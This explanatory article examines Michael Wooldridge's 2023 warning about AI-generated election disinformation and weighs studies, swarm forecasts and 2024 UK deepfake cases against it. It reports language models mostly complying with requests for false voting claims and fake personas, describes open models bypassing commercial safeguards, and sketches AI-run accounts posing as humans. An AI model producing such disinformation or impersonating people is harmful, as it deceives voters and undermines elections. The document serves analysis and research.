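# Michael Wooldridge on deepfakes, misinformation and AI in elections

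## What did Michael Wooldridge warn about, and why did he put it first?

Michael Wooldridge is a British computer scientist and a professor at the University of Oxford. In May 2023, with national elections approaching in Britain and the United States, he told the Guardian that disinformation was his main worry about artificial intelligence. He feared that people would use AI to write false stories and push them at voters. Many others gave similar warnings that year, but his is worth examining because he described a fairly specific procedure, with a time estimate, and because he put disinformation ahead of the more dramatic fear that AI could one day escape human control.

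Wooldridge is Ashall Professor of the Foundations of AI and has published more than 450 scientific articles, according to Thinking Digital's *Michael Wooldridge*, a conference speaker profile. He came to Oxford from Liverpool in 2012 and became head of the computer science department in 2014. His field is multi-agent systems, in which many programs, each with its own goals, have to cooperate, bargain or compete. It uses mathematics from logic, game theory and social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision, for instance by voting. In 2023 he was also director of foundational AI research at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. He often explains AI to the public in popular books and lectures and in evidence to parliamentary committees, and in 2025 he won the Royal Society's Michael Faraday Prize for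 science communication. What a language model can produce falls within his field, but he is not a specialist in political persuasion. His views on how voters respond to that output are well informed but probably deserve less weight.

Misinformation is false or misleading information that the people spreading it may believe. Disinformation is false information made and spread to deceive. A story can start as disinformation and become misinformation when honest people share it. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video on request. It includes the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which developers train on very large amounts of text. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Deepfakes range from crude to convincing. Much AI disinformation involves no deepfake, since a false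 news story under an invented byline need not imitate anybody.

### The Guardian interview of May 2023

In remarks the Guardian published on 20 May 2023, Wooldridge said disinformation was "number one on the list" of his worries about AI. His reasons were that elections were coming in the UK and the US, social media already spread falsehoods very effectively, and generative AI could now produce disinformation "on an industrial scale".

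He then gave three examples of people a chatbot's output could target: a Conservative voter in the home counties (the mostly prosperous counties around London), a Labour voter in a city, and a Republican supporter in the American midwest. He estimated that someone with a little programming experience could set up the fake identities and start generating the stories in an afternoon.

An operator would write a short program that sends requests to a chatbot, each describing a type of reader and the false claim the operator wants that reader to accept. The chatbot would write a version for each type of reader, the program would post the results under invented names, and social media users would share whatever caught their interest. Most of this was possible before 2023, as fake accounts and automatic posting software were already old problems. But the writing was expensive, because a propagandist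 who wanted a thousand different stories needed people to write them. Posting one text a thousand times to save money made the operation easy to spot. Generative AI removes most of that expense.

The examples are coarse. Each consists of a party and a type of place, and a campaign could easily write three leaflets by hand. AI saves much work only when the operator wants hundreds or thousands of versions, or wants to change them daily as the news changes, so much of the argument depends on the phrase "industrial scale".

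Wooldridge's argument was also about the supply of such stories. He did not estimate how many people would see them, believe them, or vote differently as a result. He could be right about what an afternoon's work could produce even if the stories had no effect on an election.

The Guardian's reporters, not Wooldridge, added the article's examples of fabricated pictures of Donald Trump's arrest, the fake image of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket, and a cloned voice of Joe Biden. These deepfakes illustrate a different danger, because they depict very famous people and were seen by large audiences and quickly examined by journalists, whereas Wooldridge had described unremarkable text written for ordinary voters.

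### Fake news in his 2020 book

The view was older than ChatGPT. Wooldridge's popular history of AI came out in Britain in 2020 as *The Road to Conscious Machines*; the American edition has the title *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*. The book's published description sums up its argument: public debate dwells on unlikely prospects such as sentient machines and robot takeovers, and these anxieties distract people from "more immediate risks", a range that runs "from algorithmic bias to fake news". (Algorithmic bias is the tendency of some automated systems to treat certain groups of people unfairly, often because the data behind them was skewed.)

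The worry about fake news and the complaint about distraction, both part of the later warning, already appear there, but fake news is listed as one near-term risk among others rather than ranked first. It seems to have moved up because tools arrived that anyone could use. In remarks reported in August 2023, Wooldridge called that year the first of "mass market, general purpose AI tools", by which he meant ChatGPT (CapeTowner, 2023). He did not offer this as an explanation for his ranking, but it fits. In 2020 a person who wanted software to write persuasive fake news needed some expertise and access to a suitable model, whereas by 2023 a chatbot account was enough.

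### The Christmas Lectures of December 2023

Wooldridge reached his largest audience for these ideas at the end of that year, when he gave three Royal Institution Christmas Lectures under the title "The Truth about AI". Michael Faraday founded the series in 1825 to interest young people in science, and the BBC televises it. The lectures are aimed at 11- to 17-year-olds and draw about three million views a year, according to the University of Oxford's *2023 Royal Institution Christmas Lectures*.

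Disinformation came up in the last lecture, "The future of AI: dream or a nightmare?", which BBC Four broadcast on 28 December. The hour-long programme also covered driverless cars, bias, AI in weapons and whether it is wrong to kick a robot dog. The Royal Institution's summary says the lecture covered the dangers of "fake news" and the way AI algorithms can lead to online "echo chambers" that help to foment extreme views. An echo chamber is an online space where people mostly meet opinions they already hold. It can form without any generative AI. A recommender system, the software that picks what to show next on a social media site, learns what a user responds to and supplies more of it, so someone who responds to angry political posts will see more of them. The lecture therefore covered AI's role in spreading falsehood as well as producing it, whereas the May interview had treated social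 media simply as a powerful channel.

Wooldridge also demonstrated deepfake technology to the audience and asked whether AI means people can no longer trust their eyes. In *The Truth about AI 3/3*, the Royal Institution lists Hassan Ugail of the University of Bradford and Alisa Patotskaya of the company Immersive Fox among the contributors. The demonstration extended his public warnings from written stories to faked pictures of real people.

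Wooldridge brought in Vian Bakir, professor of journalism and political communication at Bangor University, for the section on politics. She had also advised the production team on AI and disinformation, according to Bangor University's *Vian Bakir and the Royal Institution Christmas Lectures* (2024). They talked for about ten minutes in front of teenagers, as Bakir recalls in *Televised Royal Institution Christmas Lectures 2023*. She had to identify the key issue with disinformation, AI and politics, given how many countries would vote in 2024.

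Bakir chose microtargeting, which means using data about people to send different messages to small groups or individuals. She explained why in Emotional AI's *The Truth about AI* (2023), and the points that follow are hers, not Wooldridge's. Advertising software and recommender systems learn about people from the data they leave online. Campaigners, often with AI's help, write messages that play on the hopes and fears of a particular kind of user, and AI then delivers each message when that user seems most persuadable. In the era of mass media, by contrast, everybody received the same message at the same time.

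Bakir acknowledged that microtargeting has benefits, such as reaching people who often don't vote, including young adults, and telling voters about issues that matter to them personally. Her main concern was microtargeted disinformation. Only the targeted users see it, so nobody else knows who has received it or how widely it has spread, and journalists, fact-checkers and rival parties cannot rebut it.

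As evidence, she pointed to attempts to keep people from voting. In 2016, Donald Trump's digital campaign identified voters who did not support him and sent them discouraging messages. To find these voters, it used Lookalike Audiences, a Facebook tool that identifies users who resemble a given set of people. The reported targets were idealistic white liberals, young women and African Americans. In 2020, Spanish-speaking voters in the United States received disinformation about basic voting details, along with messages meant to intimidate them. Before the Brexit referendum, the data firm Cambridge Analytica offered voter suppression in its pitch to Leave.EU, an unofficial campaign group.

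In these cases people tried, or in the last one offered, to do such things, but the cases don't show how many voters stayed at home as a result. They also all predate ChatGPT, which partly weakens and partly supports Wooldridge's argument. Campaigns had microtargeting well before generative AI and could misuse it without a chatbot. But this also meant that when generative AI arrived, campaigns already had a way to deliver targeted messages and lacked only a way to write them with little effort.

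Bakir's point about secrecy fills a gap in what Wooldridge had told the Guardian. A fake video of a party leader may get a public rebuttal within hours if enough people see it, but a false message about polling day that goes to a few hundred people may never get one. If that is right, the sort of text Wooldridge described could do harm that a famous deepfake could not. That harm would be much harder to measure afterwards, so a lack of visible cases would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

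### Why disinformation came before existential risk

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Wooldridge has been consistently doubtful about it. He told the Guardian in August 2023 that he was not losing sleep over the recent growth of AI, and Fox News covered the interview in *Voters address concerns surrounding artificial intelligence*. That December he appeared on the BBC radio programme The Life Scientific, and the programme's description, *Michael Wooldridge on AI and sentient robots* (2023), quotes him calling the most common fears about AI "misplaced". It then contrasts science-fiction stories with "real and present concerns", including deepfakes and electoral disinformation. The programme makers chose that wording, but it is very close to the argument of the 2020 book.

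He said more in *'Would you swear at ChatGPT if it had a head?'*, a BBC Science Focus interview previewing the Christmas Lectures. Fears that technology threatens civilisation are nothing new, he said, and he remembered people in the 1970s worrying that pocket calculators would stop children learning arithmetic. He guessed that AI would turn out to be "just another tool", and hoped to show there was "nothing to be afraid of with AI". He was answering a question about homework and entertainment, so the calculator comparison shouldn't be given too much weight as a reply to arguments about extinction. He also said he wanted children to be aware of the risks.

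Wooldridge probably ranked disinformation first mainly because he sees AI as a tool. If an AI system has no aims of its own, the danger comes from the aims of the people using it. Disinformation is a clear example because it takes a person with a motive to lie and a machine that writes fluently, and both were common by 2023. An AI takeover would need a kind of machine that Wooldridge considered a remote prospect.

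He still held this view in February 2026. In BBC Inside Science's *Does new science get us closer to finding out how life on earth began?* (2026), the presenter asked him about research in which language models that had learned to write insecure code also misbehaved in unrelated areas. Wooldridge thought it was a mistake to treat AI systems like living things, and he disagreed with some scientists' suggestion that such models be studied a little like animals. "There is no mind on the other side of the screen," he said. He added that developers were getting much better at dealing with bad behaviour.

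People who take existential risk seriously would answer that the absence of a mind settles very little. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who also contributed to the third Christmas Lecture, has argued for years that a capable system could do enormous damage by pursuing a badly specified objective, even without consciousness or malice. This seems to be the main point of disagreement. Wooldridge's remarks count against the Terminator version of the fear, which he complains about most, but leave Russell's version largely unanswered.

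How soon a danger will arrive is also a separate question from how bad it would be. Wooldridge's ranking was easy to defend in May 2023 as a judgement about urgency, because elections have dates and a government with eighteen months to prepare for one has good reason to deal with the danger early. Showing that disinformation was the greater danger overall would take a separate argument, and in his interviews that year he said much more about how near the danger was than about how large. The claim that one worry distracts from the other also needs support, since it assumes that attention given to distant risks reduces the attention available for near ones.

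Wooldridge's list was not entirely fixed. In the August interview, the danger that made the headlines was AI as a "boss from hell". CapeTowner reported that he described software that could monitor every email, offer workers continual feedback and perhaps decide whom to fire. He said that early examples already existed, which he found "very, very disturbing". He did not say that this danger had overtaken disinformation, but the interview suggests that "number one on the list" recorded his view at a particular moment, with elections on the way, and that he had other present-day harms in mind that he might emphasise on another occasion.

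### What he put first by 2026

Wooldridge's best documented warnings about elections came before the British campaign of May to July 2024. His Faraday Prize lecture on 18 February 2026, "This is not the AI we were promised", focused instead on how strange and unreliable current systems are. They appear to be "confident, articulate experts", in the words of the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026). Wooldridge contrasted language models, which match patterns across vast amounts of data, with what he called "algorithmic intelligence", in which a computer works out a precise and dependable answer to a well-defined problem. He argued that the models are often inconsistent and have trouble revising their beliefs when new information arrives, according to Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026). The college's account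 does not mention disinformation or elections.

Wooldridge came closer to the old theme in his BBC Inside Science interview a week later. He said that a language model "has no conception of what truth is" and gives the most plausible response to a prompt, which sometimes happens to be true. His one wish for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had been that it would admit when it did not know something. He was talking about hallucination, where a model makes things up without anyone intending it to, so by the definitions above the result is misinformation at most. But the same property also helps liars, because a system built to give plausible responses will write a believable false story as readily as a true one, unless its developers have trained it to refuse.

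In 2026, the warning Wooldridge pressed hardest was about accidents. He argued that commercial pressure to get products to market could lead to a major AI disaster, and he predicted that one would happen, as RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) reported in March. His examples were a lethal software update for self-driving vehicles and an AI-driven breach of airline systems, either of which could permanently damage public trust in the technology. Election interference was not among the examples, but he returned to it that year in a comment on AI swarms, which are large groups of AI-run accounts that coordinate with each other while posing as independent people. He doesn't appear to have withdrawn his May 2023 ranking, but he did not repeat it in these later appearances.

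## Can AI produce and target disinformation in the way he described?

The procedure Wooldridge described to the Guardian has four steps: produce false stories cheaply, pass them off as the work of real people, tailor them to a type of voter, and change what that voter thinks. The evidence that AI can do the first two is strong, and was already fairly strong by the summer of 2024. AI can also change minds, at least when people agree to talk to it. But tailoring, which his three example voters were meant to illustrate, seems to add very little.

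### Writing the stories

The closest test of the first step came from the Alan Turing Institute. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024) put 2,200 requests to 13 language models released between 2019 and April 2024. The requests, called DisElect, were all set in Britain. Half were for false claims about voting, such as a changed polling date or a library card counting as voter ID. The other half were for invented stories about 50 real MPs. The researchers asked for news items, profiles of made-up social media users, posts reacting to the news and replies agreeing with those posts, which is more or less Wooldridge's afternoon project without the posting.

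The models mostly complied. Only three (Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro) refused more than a tenth of the requests in any category. Across all 13, the models refused outright 6.8% of the requests about voting and 12.4% of those about MPs. Roughly another fifth of the answers were evasive. But the five oldest models produced more than four fifths of the evasive or incoherent answers, which suggests that those models were unable to do the task rather than trained to avoid it.

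Llama 2 and Gemma also refused some innocent questions about elections. All three models that refused requests did so more often when asked to write in a right-wing voice than a left-wing one, and more often when the target was a Labour MP than a Conservative. Williams and colleagues doubted that training models to refuse could be a full solution, because many of the requests look harmless individually. For example, a request for a post complaining about a polling station is suspicious only when the same person asks for hundreds of them.

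They compared the cost of producing ten news articles a day for a month. One Chinese content company, at about $15 an article, would charge around $4,500. Gemini would produce the same volume for 30 cents, and Llama 3 on a rented machine for about $9. Some smaller models run on an ordinary personal computer, so the cost could fall to nothing. The comparison covers only the writing. Creating accounts, hiding them from the platforms and finding an audience also cost money, and probably make up most of the bill once the text is nearly free.

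All 13 models are now obsolete, and current ones write better. Refusal rates may also have changed, but they matter less because an operator can pick a model that doesn't refuse. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) took a small model that anyone can download and added a system for selecting its most persuasive replies. It was then about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's far larger commercial model. Safeguards on the leading commercial products wouldn't stop someone who used this method.

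### Passing as human

For the second step, Williams and colleagues recruited 2,340 people in Britain. Each participant saw texts from a single model mixed with an equal number written by people, and had to say which were which. Readers guessing at random would label 50% of the AI output as human, so scores around that level mean that readers could not tell the difference. For nine of the 13 models, readers labelled the output as human more than half the time. The figure was 62% for Llama 3 and 59% for Gemini, both higher than for the human-written texts shown beside them.

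The results were weaker for local material. On average, readers took 53% of the AI texts attacking an MP from the left for human work, and 48% of those attacking from the right. The figure fell to 44% when Londoners read texts about a false change to the date of local elections. So in 2024 the models were worst at the quiet, local falsehood about voting that Bakir worried about most. The newer models in the study generally did better than the older ones, so that gap has probably narrowed, but this can't be confirmed from the study.

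Readers in the experiment had an advantage over social media users because they knew that some of the text came from a machine and were looking for it. They also saw many items from the same model together, which made repeated phrases easier to spot. But they could judge only the text, while a suspicious social media user can also check how old an account is and which accounts it interacts with.

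The more often participants took a model's texts for human, the more often they took the human texts for AI, with a correlation of −0.92. Williams and colleagues partly expected this, because participants would probably assume that about half the texts were artificial and answer accordingly. They also thought it might be an early sign that convincing fakes make people distrust honest writing.

Later work has studied conversations rather than single posts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), chatbots talked to people who were not told whether their partner was human. Participants rated the chatbots as more human-like when the researchers limited their messages to the length and speed of a human typist's, a restriction that any operator could copy. The paper also cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations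 already use AI for text conversations with voters.

### Does tailoring the message help?

Each of Wooldridge's three example voters would get a version of the story written for them. The best evidence on whether this works comes from the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which is by far the largest of its kind. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that no chatbot had tried to persuade.

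The researchers gave some of the models personal information about participants. In the simplest method, the model received the participant's starting score and a written explanation of it. In others, the researchers trained models on people's political views and details such as age, gender and party, or used such details to select the reply most likely to persuade that person. In the version of the paper accepted by *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues put the average gain from personalisation at 0.43 points, compared with 8.5 points for a conversation without it, and no method of personalisation added more than one point.

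An American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), similarly found that messages customised to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain noted that this goes against most of the earlier literature, which recommended fitting a message to the audience's values.

A well-known experiment, reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), points the other way. People debated either a human or GPT-4, and GPT-4 clearly beat the human debaters only when it had basic personal details about its opponent. But the experiment mainly compared GPT-4 with humans, so a clear win with personal details and an unclear one without them do not by themselves show how much the details added. The British study was much larger and compared personalised AI with ordinary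 AI directly, so it deserves more weight on this question.

A story written specially for a home counties Conservative would therefore probably do little better than a good general-purpose one. The models in the British study had much more information about people than their party and region, and it hardly helped. This weakens Wooldridge's example and much of the wider alarm about microtargeting, but it doesn't affect his point about industrial scale. If anything, it makes the operator's work easier, since there would be less need to collect data on anybody.

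Still, the researchers in these experiments assigned the issue and tailored only how the model argued about it. A real operator could choose the issue too, sending one voter a story about inheritance tax and another a story about hospital closures, and could skip anyone who wasn't interested. The 0.43 points don't include any benefit from matching the subject to the person. They also don't measure secrecy, which was Bakir's concern and doesn't depend on the targeted version being more persuasive. And varied wording helps an operator avoid detection, whether or not it persuades anyone.

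### Does it change what voters think?

Among the stronger models in the British study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by almost 12 points on the 100-point scale, and GPT-4.5 by 10 to 11. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective features would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. When they followed up with some participants a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

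The other large study of 2025, by Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues in *Nature*, dealt with candidates in real elections. About two months before the 2024 US presidential vote, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot promoting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that three rounds of messages raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that roughly a third of this increase remained a month later. The chatbots did more to win over opponents than to energize existing supporters. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, candidate ratings moved by about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*.

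Vargiu and Nai compare these figures with political advertising, which they say shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is useful but inexact, because someone's support for Harris can rise three points, from 20 to 23 out of 100, and they will still vote for Trump.

The chatbots in the British study were most persuasive when told to supply plenty of facts and evidence, and the conversations with the most checkable claims tended to persuade people most. Accuracy suffered as a result, with about 30% of claims inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations, compared with 16% on average. But the falsehoods don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more convincing. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, an author of both 2025 studies,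 told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

This is only mildly reassuring, because people were also poor at noticing when a chatbot was wrong. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether participants felt lied to. The chatbots also moved opinion 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is still detectable, but an operator who started in the spring would have little of that effect left by an autumn election without contacting the same people again.

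### Why a social media feed is different

Wooldridge was talking about stories that people come across on social media, whereas most of these experiments measured long private conversations. The nearest equivalent to his case is a written message that the reader can't reply to. In three experiments with 4,829 people in total, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*) found that reading AI-written messages shifted opinions, even on polarised subjects such as a ban on assault weapons. The British study also included 200-word messages, which moved opinion by 6.1 to 6.9 points, several points less than conversations with the same models.

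Even those figures apply only if people read all 200 words. The researchers paid participants to read carefully, while people looking at a feed see many other things on the screen, including posts arguing the opposite. If one in a hundred people shown a story read it as carefully as a paid participant would, the average shift among everyone shown it would be less than a tenth of a point. The true proportion is unknown, but attention could easily matter more than how well the story is written.

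Short posts also take away the AI's main advantage. The chatbots in the 2026 experiments wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it no longer outperformed debaters who had received coaching, though matching them is still a high standard for a fake account.

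Some differences favour the operator. Participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), whereas a story posted under an invented name carries no such warning. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that people are less convinced by chatbots they think are politically biased, which gives an operator a good reason to disguise the AI as a friendly neighbour. An operator can also repeat a message in people's feeds for months. On balance, though, any one post probably has a far smaller effect than those measured in these studies.

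This argument largely doesn't apply to false information about voting arrangements. These experiments measured opinions about policies and candidates, which are hard to shift because people already have them. Few voters have firm views about whether a polling station has moved. A false notice saying it has could stop someone from voting even if they believed it for only a day, and none of the experiments tested that.

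### AI swarms

On 22 January 2026, *Science* published *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a warning by 22 researchers about swarms of coordinated AI-run accounts. The paper defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adjust to people's reactions in real time, need very little human supervision, and can work across several platforms.

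Older botnets, which are networks of automated or centrally run fake accounts, mostly posted or liked the same material repeatedly so that a platform's software would treat it as popular. Operators had to write the scripts and schedules, and the similarity between accounts made them fairly easy to catch. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, describe a swarm as less like a megaphone and more like a social organism. In a swarm, one account might pose as a retired nurse who posts about gardening for months before mentioning politics, while another argues with her and gradually comes to agree. The software could try different approaches, see which got a response and use those in other accounts.

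They are most concerned about "synthetic consensus", which UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) explains as the illusion that everyone agrees. People judge what is normal or reasonable partly by what others seem to think. If the same view turns up among football fans, parents and members of a local history group, a reader may reasonably take it as evidence that many people reached it separately. But if one operator runs all those accounts, they represent only one opinion. No single post has to be persuasive, or even false. The weak results for tailored arguments therefore don't settle whether swarms would work, since a swarm would rely more on apparent numbers than on argument.

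Much of this is a forecast. The article is a policy paper, not a report of an experiment, and Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe "conditional claims that may materialize". The activity they treat as already observed is more limited: deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, invented news outlets, and a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda that copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. Williams and colleagues had already listed some cases closer to a swarm, including a Russian government bot farm that used generative AI and an AI-assisted network supporting Rwanda's leading party. These cases show that propagandists use the tools, but none is a documented swarm of the self-directing kind in the definition, and none shows such a swarm changing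 an election.

Wooldridge did not co-write the paper, but he told the Guardian that month that such predictions were not "fanciful". His view carries some weight as a judgement about what someone could build, because coordinating many independent programs is the central problem of his field. It also fits the evidence that AI can produce convincing text cheaply. His expertise is less helpful for judging whether a swarm would sway voters.

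Other researchers are more doubtful about that part. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, argue that people overestimate AI's overall effect on elections. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI out-argues champions, but they point out that platforms' identity checks may stop it from reaching its targets. They add that how many people see a message usually varies far more than how persuasive it is. One of them, Christopher Summerfield, also signed the swarm warning, so the two sides overlap.

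Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter can be used to support either side. About 1% of users saw 70% of what the Internet Research Agency posted there, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues use the case to illustrate the limits of human-run operations, which are expensive, slow and unable to test many approaches, and they expect AI to remove those limits. But the figures fit at least as well with the explanation that most voters never saw the posts and the few who did were already interested in such material. If so, more accounts and better writing would help only if they reached people the Russians missed. A swarm of AI-run accounts that spent months settling into ordinary online communities might do that, but there is no public example yet of one succeeding.

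## Did AI fakes affect the 2024 UK general election or later votes?

Britain voted on 4 July 2024, just over a year after Wooldridge's warning, and researchers who looked for an effect of AI fakes on the result did not find one. They were probably right that there was no large effect. But their methods would have had difficulty detecting a small one, and were most likely to miss the cheap, unremarkable text he had described. Campaigns have since used far more AI, though mostly in advertising they published openly.

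### Two audio fakes before the campaign

On 8 October 2023, the opening day of Labour's annual conference, an anonymous account on X posted what it claimed was a recording of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, abusing his staff. The account said a sound engineer had confirmed the recording was genuine. The clip got more than 1.4 million views, according to The Record's *UK opposition leader targeted by AI-generated fake audio smear*.

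Reality Defender, a company that detects deepfakes, put the chance of manipulation at 75%, though it had only a copy of a copy to work from. It suspected that the creator had added background noise to fool detectors. The British government's analysis found that the clip was fake. It probably helped that two Conservative MPs, one of them the security minister, warned people about it, even though their party was 17 points behind in the polls and could have used the story.

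The clip may have started as a joke. In it, a voice like Starmer's swears at an aide over a forgotten iPad. Southern points out in *Shitposting meets Generative Artificial Intelligence and 'deep fakes'* that the account's name and picture were references to The Simpsons. Some news outlets still ran the story as real before withdrawing it. But The Record found an earlier post in which the same account said it was happy to lie about Starmer, which suggests a less innocent motive.

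A month later, a fake recording of the London mayor, Sadiq Khan, circulated online. In it, he appeared to make inflammatory remarks ahead of the Remembrance weekend commemorations, TechInformed reported. The remarks were pro-Palestinian, and organisers had planned a large pro-Palestinian march through London for the same weekend. Khan later said that the clip had almost caused "serious disorder". The immediate danger was street violence, which a fake can cause even if it fools people for only a day or so. Some accounts place the clip in the mayoral campaign of spring 2024, but the Remembrance commemorations date it to November 2023.

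Both clips came after Wooldridge's Guardian interview, and neither resembles the mass-produced written stories he described there.

### What the Turing Institute counted

Most of the British evidence comes from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute. In May 2024 it reported AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023. The 112 included elections still to come in 2024, according to the summary of the study in *Ticking Time Bomb* (Stockwell and Babuta, 2024), so the share among elections already held must have been higher than 17%. Interference here means an attempt, and the researchers found no clear evidence that any attempt had changed a result.

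After the British vote, CETaS reported 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK campaign, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. The study covered June and July 2024, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI generated content impacted recent European elections*. Carter reported in *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* that the study found no evidence of a meaningful effect on the results.

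Sam Stockwell, the lead researcher, told MPs in January 2025 that the centre "closely monitored open-source literature" about AI in the campaign (*Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*). The cases he cites come largely from journalists at the BBC, ABC News in Australia and Channel 4. So a fake was counted only if it spread widely and somebody noticed it and confirmed that AI was involved.

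This method works fairly well for a fake video of a party leader, but badly for a false message in a private WhatsApp group or a few hundred posts that each reach a few dozen people. AI-written text is especially hard to catch, because journalists are probably no better at spotting it than the readers in the Turing Institute's experiment were. The campaign group Global Witness reported that ten accounts published 60,000 posts of hate speech, disinformation and conspiracy theories during the election campaign, which were viewed 150 million times in total. Nobody has established whether AI wrote any of them. If it wrote even a modest share, 16 viral cases would be a very poor guide to how much AI material voters saw.

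Counts of deepfakes can also be too high. Southern found that several supposed deepfakes of 2024 were people doing impressions. In one clip, Wes Streeting, Labour's health spokesman, seemed to call a colleague a "silly woman", but the account holder had apparently imitated his voice and spliced it into a real interview. Experts also disagree about individual clips. Southern dismissed fake Streeting audio from the eve of the poll as a poor impression, while *Universities must lend their weight to combating AI disinformation* (Chadwick and Jennings, 2024) describes fake audio of him from the campaign as convincing.

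The conclusion about votes is better supported than the count, but mainly because the election was so one-sided. Labour beat the Conservatives by about ten points, and no plausible number of fakes could have changed who governed. Comparing the result with the polls, as CETaS had done for earlier elections, would reveal only a large effect. British polls overstated Labour's lead by several points in 2024, for reasons with no obvious link to AI, and an error that large would hide a half-point shift. A shift that small could still have changed the result in a close seat such as Hendon in London, which Labour won by 15 votes.

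Wooldridge was a research director at the same institute in 2023, though the centre's final report on the 2024 elections does not list him as an author. The report's findings make his warning look less urgent, so his connection to the institute is no obvious reason to distrust them. But much of the British evidence, including the study of AI-written disinformation, comes from this one organisation, and a second count by someone else would be useful.

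### The closest case to what he described

One 2024 operation, CopyCop, did resemble Wooldridge's afternoon project. CopyCop, which had links to a Russian disinformation network, used AI chatbots to rewrite real news stories to suit its aims, then published them on fake news sites. Chadwick and Jennings cite an investigation by the intelligence company Recorded Future, which found that the operators also told the AI to tailor content to specific audiences.

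Many of CopyCop's articles still contained the operators' instructions to the chatbot, and few people read the articles, according to Stockwell's Open Forum article *No anarchy in the UK*. However, Russian media influencers shared some of the stories with tens of thousands of users. The case suggests that by 2024 operators could easily produce such stories but struggled to find readers for them. Still, investigators are more likely to catch a network that leaves prompts in its articles than a more careful one.

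On the last weekend of the campaign, ABC News uncovered a group of foreign Facebook pages showing British users AI-generated images of asylum seekers massing on the coast. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, expressed concern, and Facebook's owner, Meta, took the pages down. But Stockwell found that members of the public had made most of the viral AI fakes, often claiming to be joking. One showed Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, playing the video game Minecraft and preparing to blow up Sunak's house. UK Election Analysis' *The threat to democracy that wasn't?* found that most of the deepfake advertisements featuring Sunak and Starmer were crude financial scams.

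### The sceptics' explanation

Helen Margetts, an Oxford professor who also directs public policy research at the Turing Institute, thinks the technology was ready for a flood of propaganda that did not come. In *The AI election that wasn't*, she reports that only about 6% of people in a Turing survey recalled seeing a political deepfake. Parties did little precise targeting, partly because social media companies had tightened their rules on it. The false claims that reached nearly everyone came from politicians. For example, the Conservatives kept repeating their figure for Labour's tax plans after Treasury officials had refuted it.

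Simon and Altay (2025) give a fuller version of the argument in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. For AI misinformation to have the effect people fear, AI has to increase the supply of false stories more than that of reliable ones, the extra stories have to reach people, and those people have to be persuaded. Simon and Altay grant the first step for the sake of argument but think the process mostly fails at the second. Voters already receive more political messages than they can take in. A small, motivated group accounts for most reading of false news, and its members seek it out and could already find plenty online before ChatGPT.

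On this view, more realistic fakes don't help much either. An old photograph with a false caption is enough if it supports a story people already like. People also pay more attention to who shared a video than to how realistic it looks, and AI can't easily give an unknown account the BBC's reputation.

Even messages that reach voters tend to have very little effect. Simon and Altay cite a 2017 review of 40 field experiments on American campaigns, which estimated that contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on which candidate people choose in general elections. In another study, researchers showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal impact. Most people's votes depend far more on party loyalty, social identity and personal circumstances.

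This is a strong argument against the idea that more stories change more votes. If propagandists lack attention and trust rather than stories, the cheaper production that worried Wooldridge gives them more of what they already had. The chatbot experiments on paid participants don't refute the argument.

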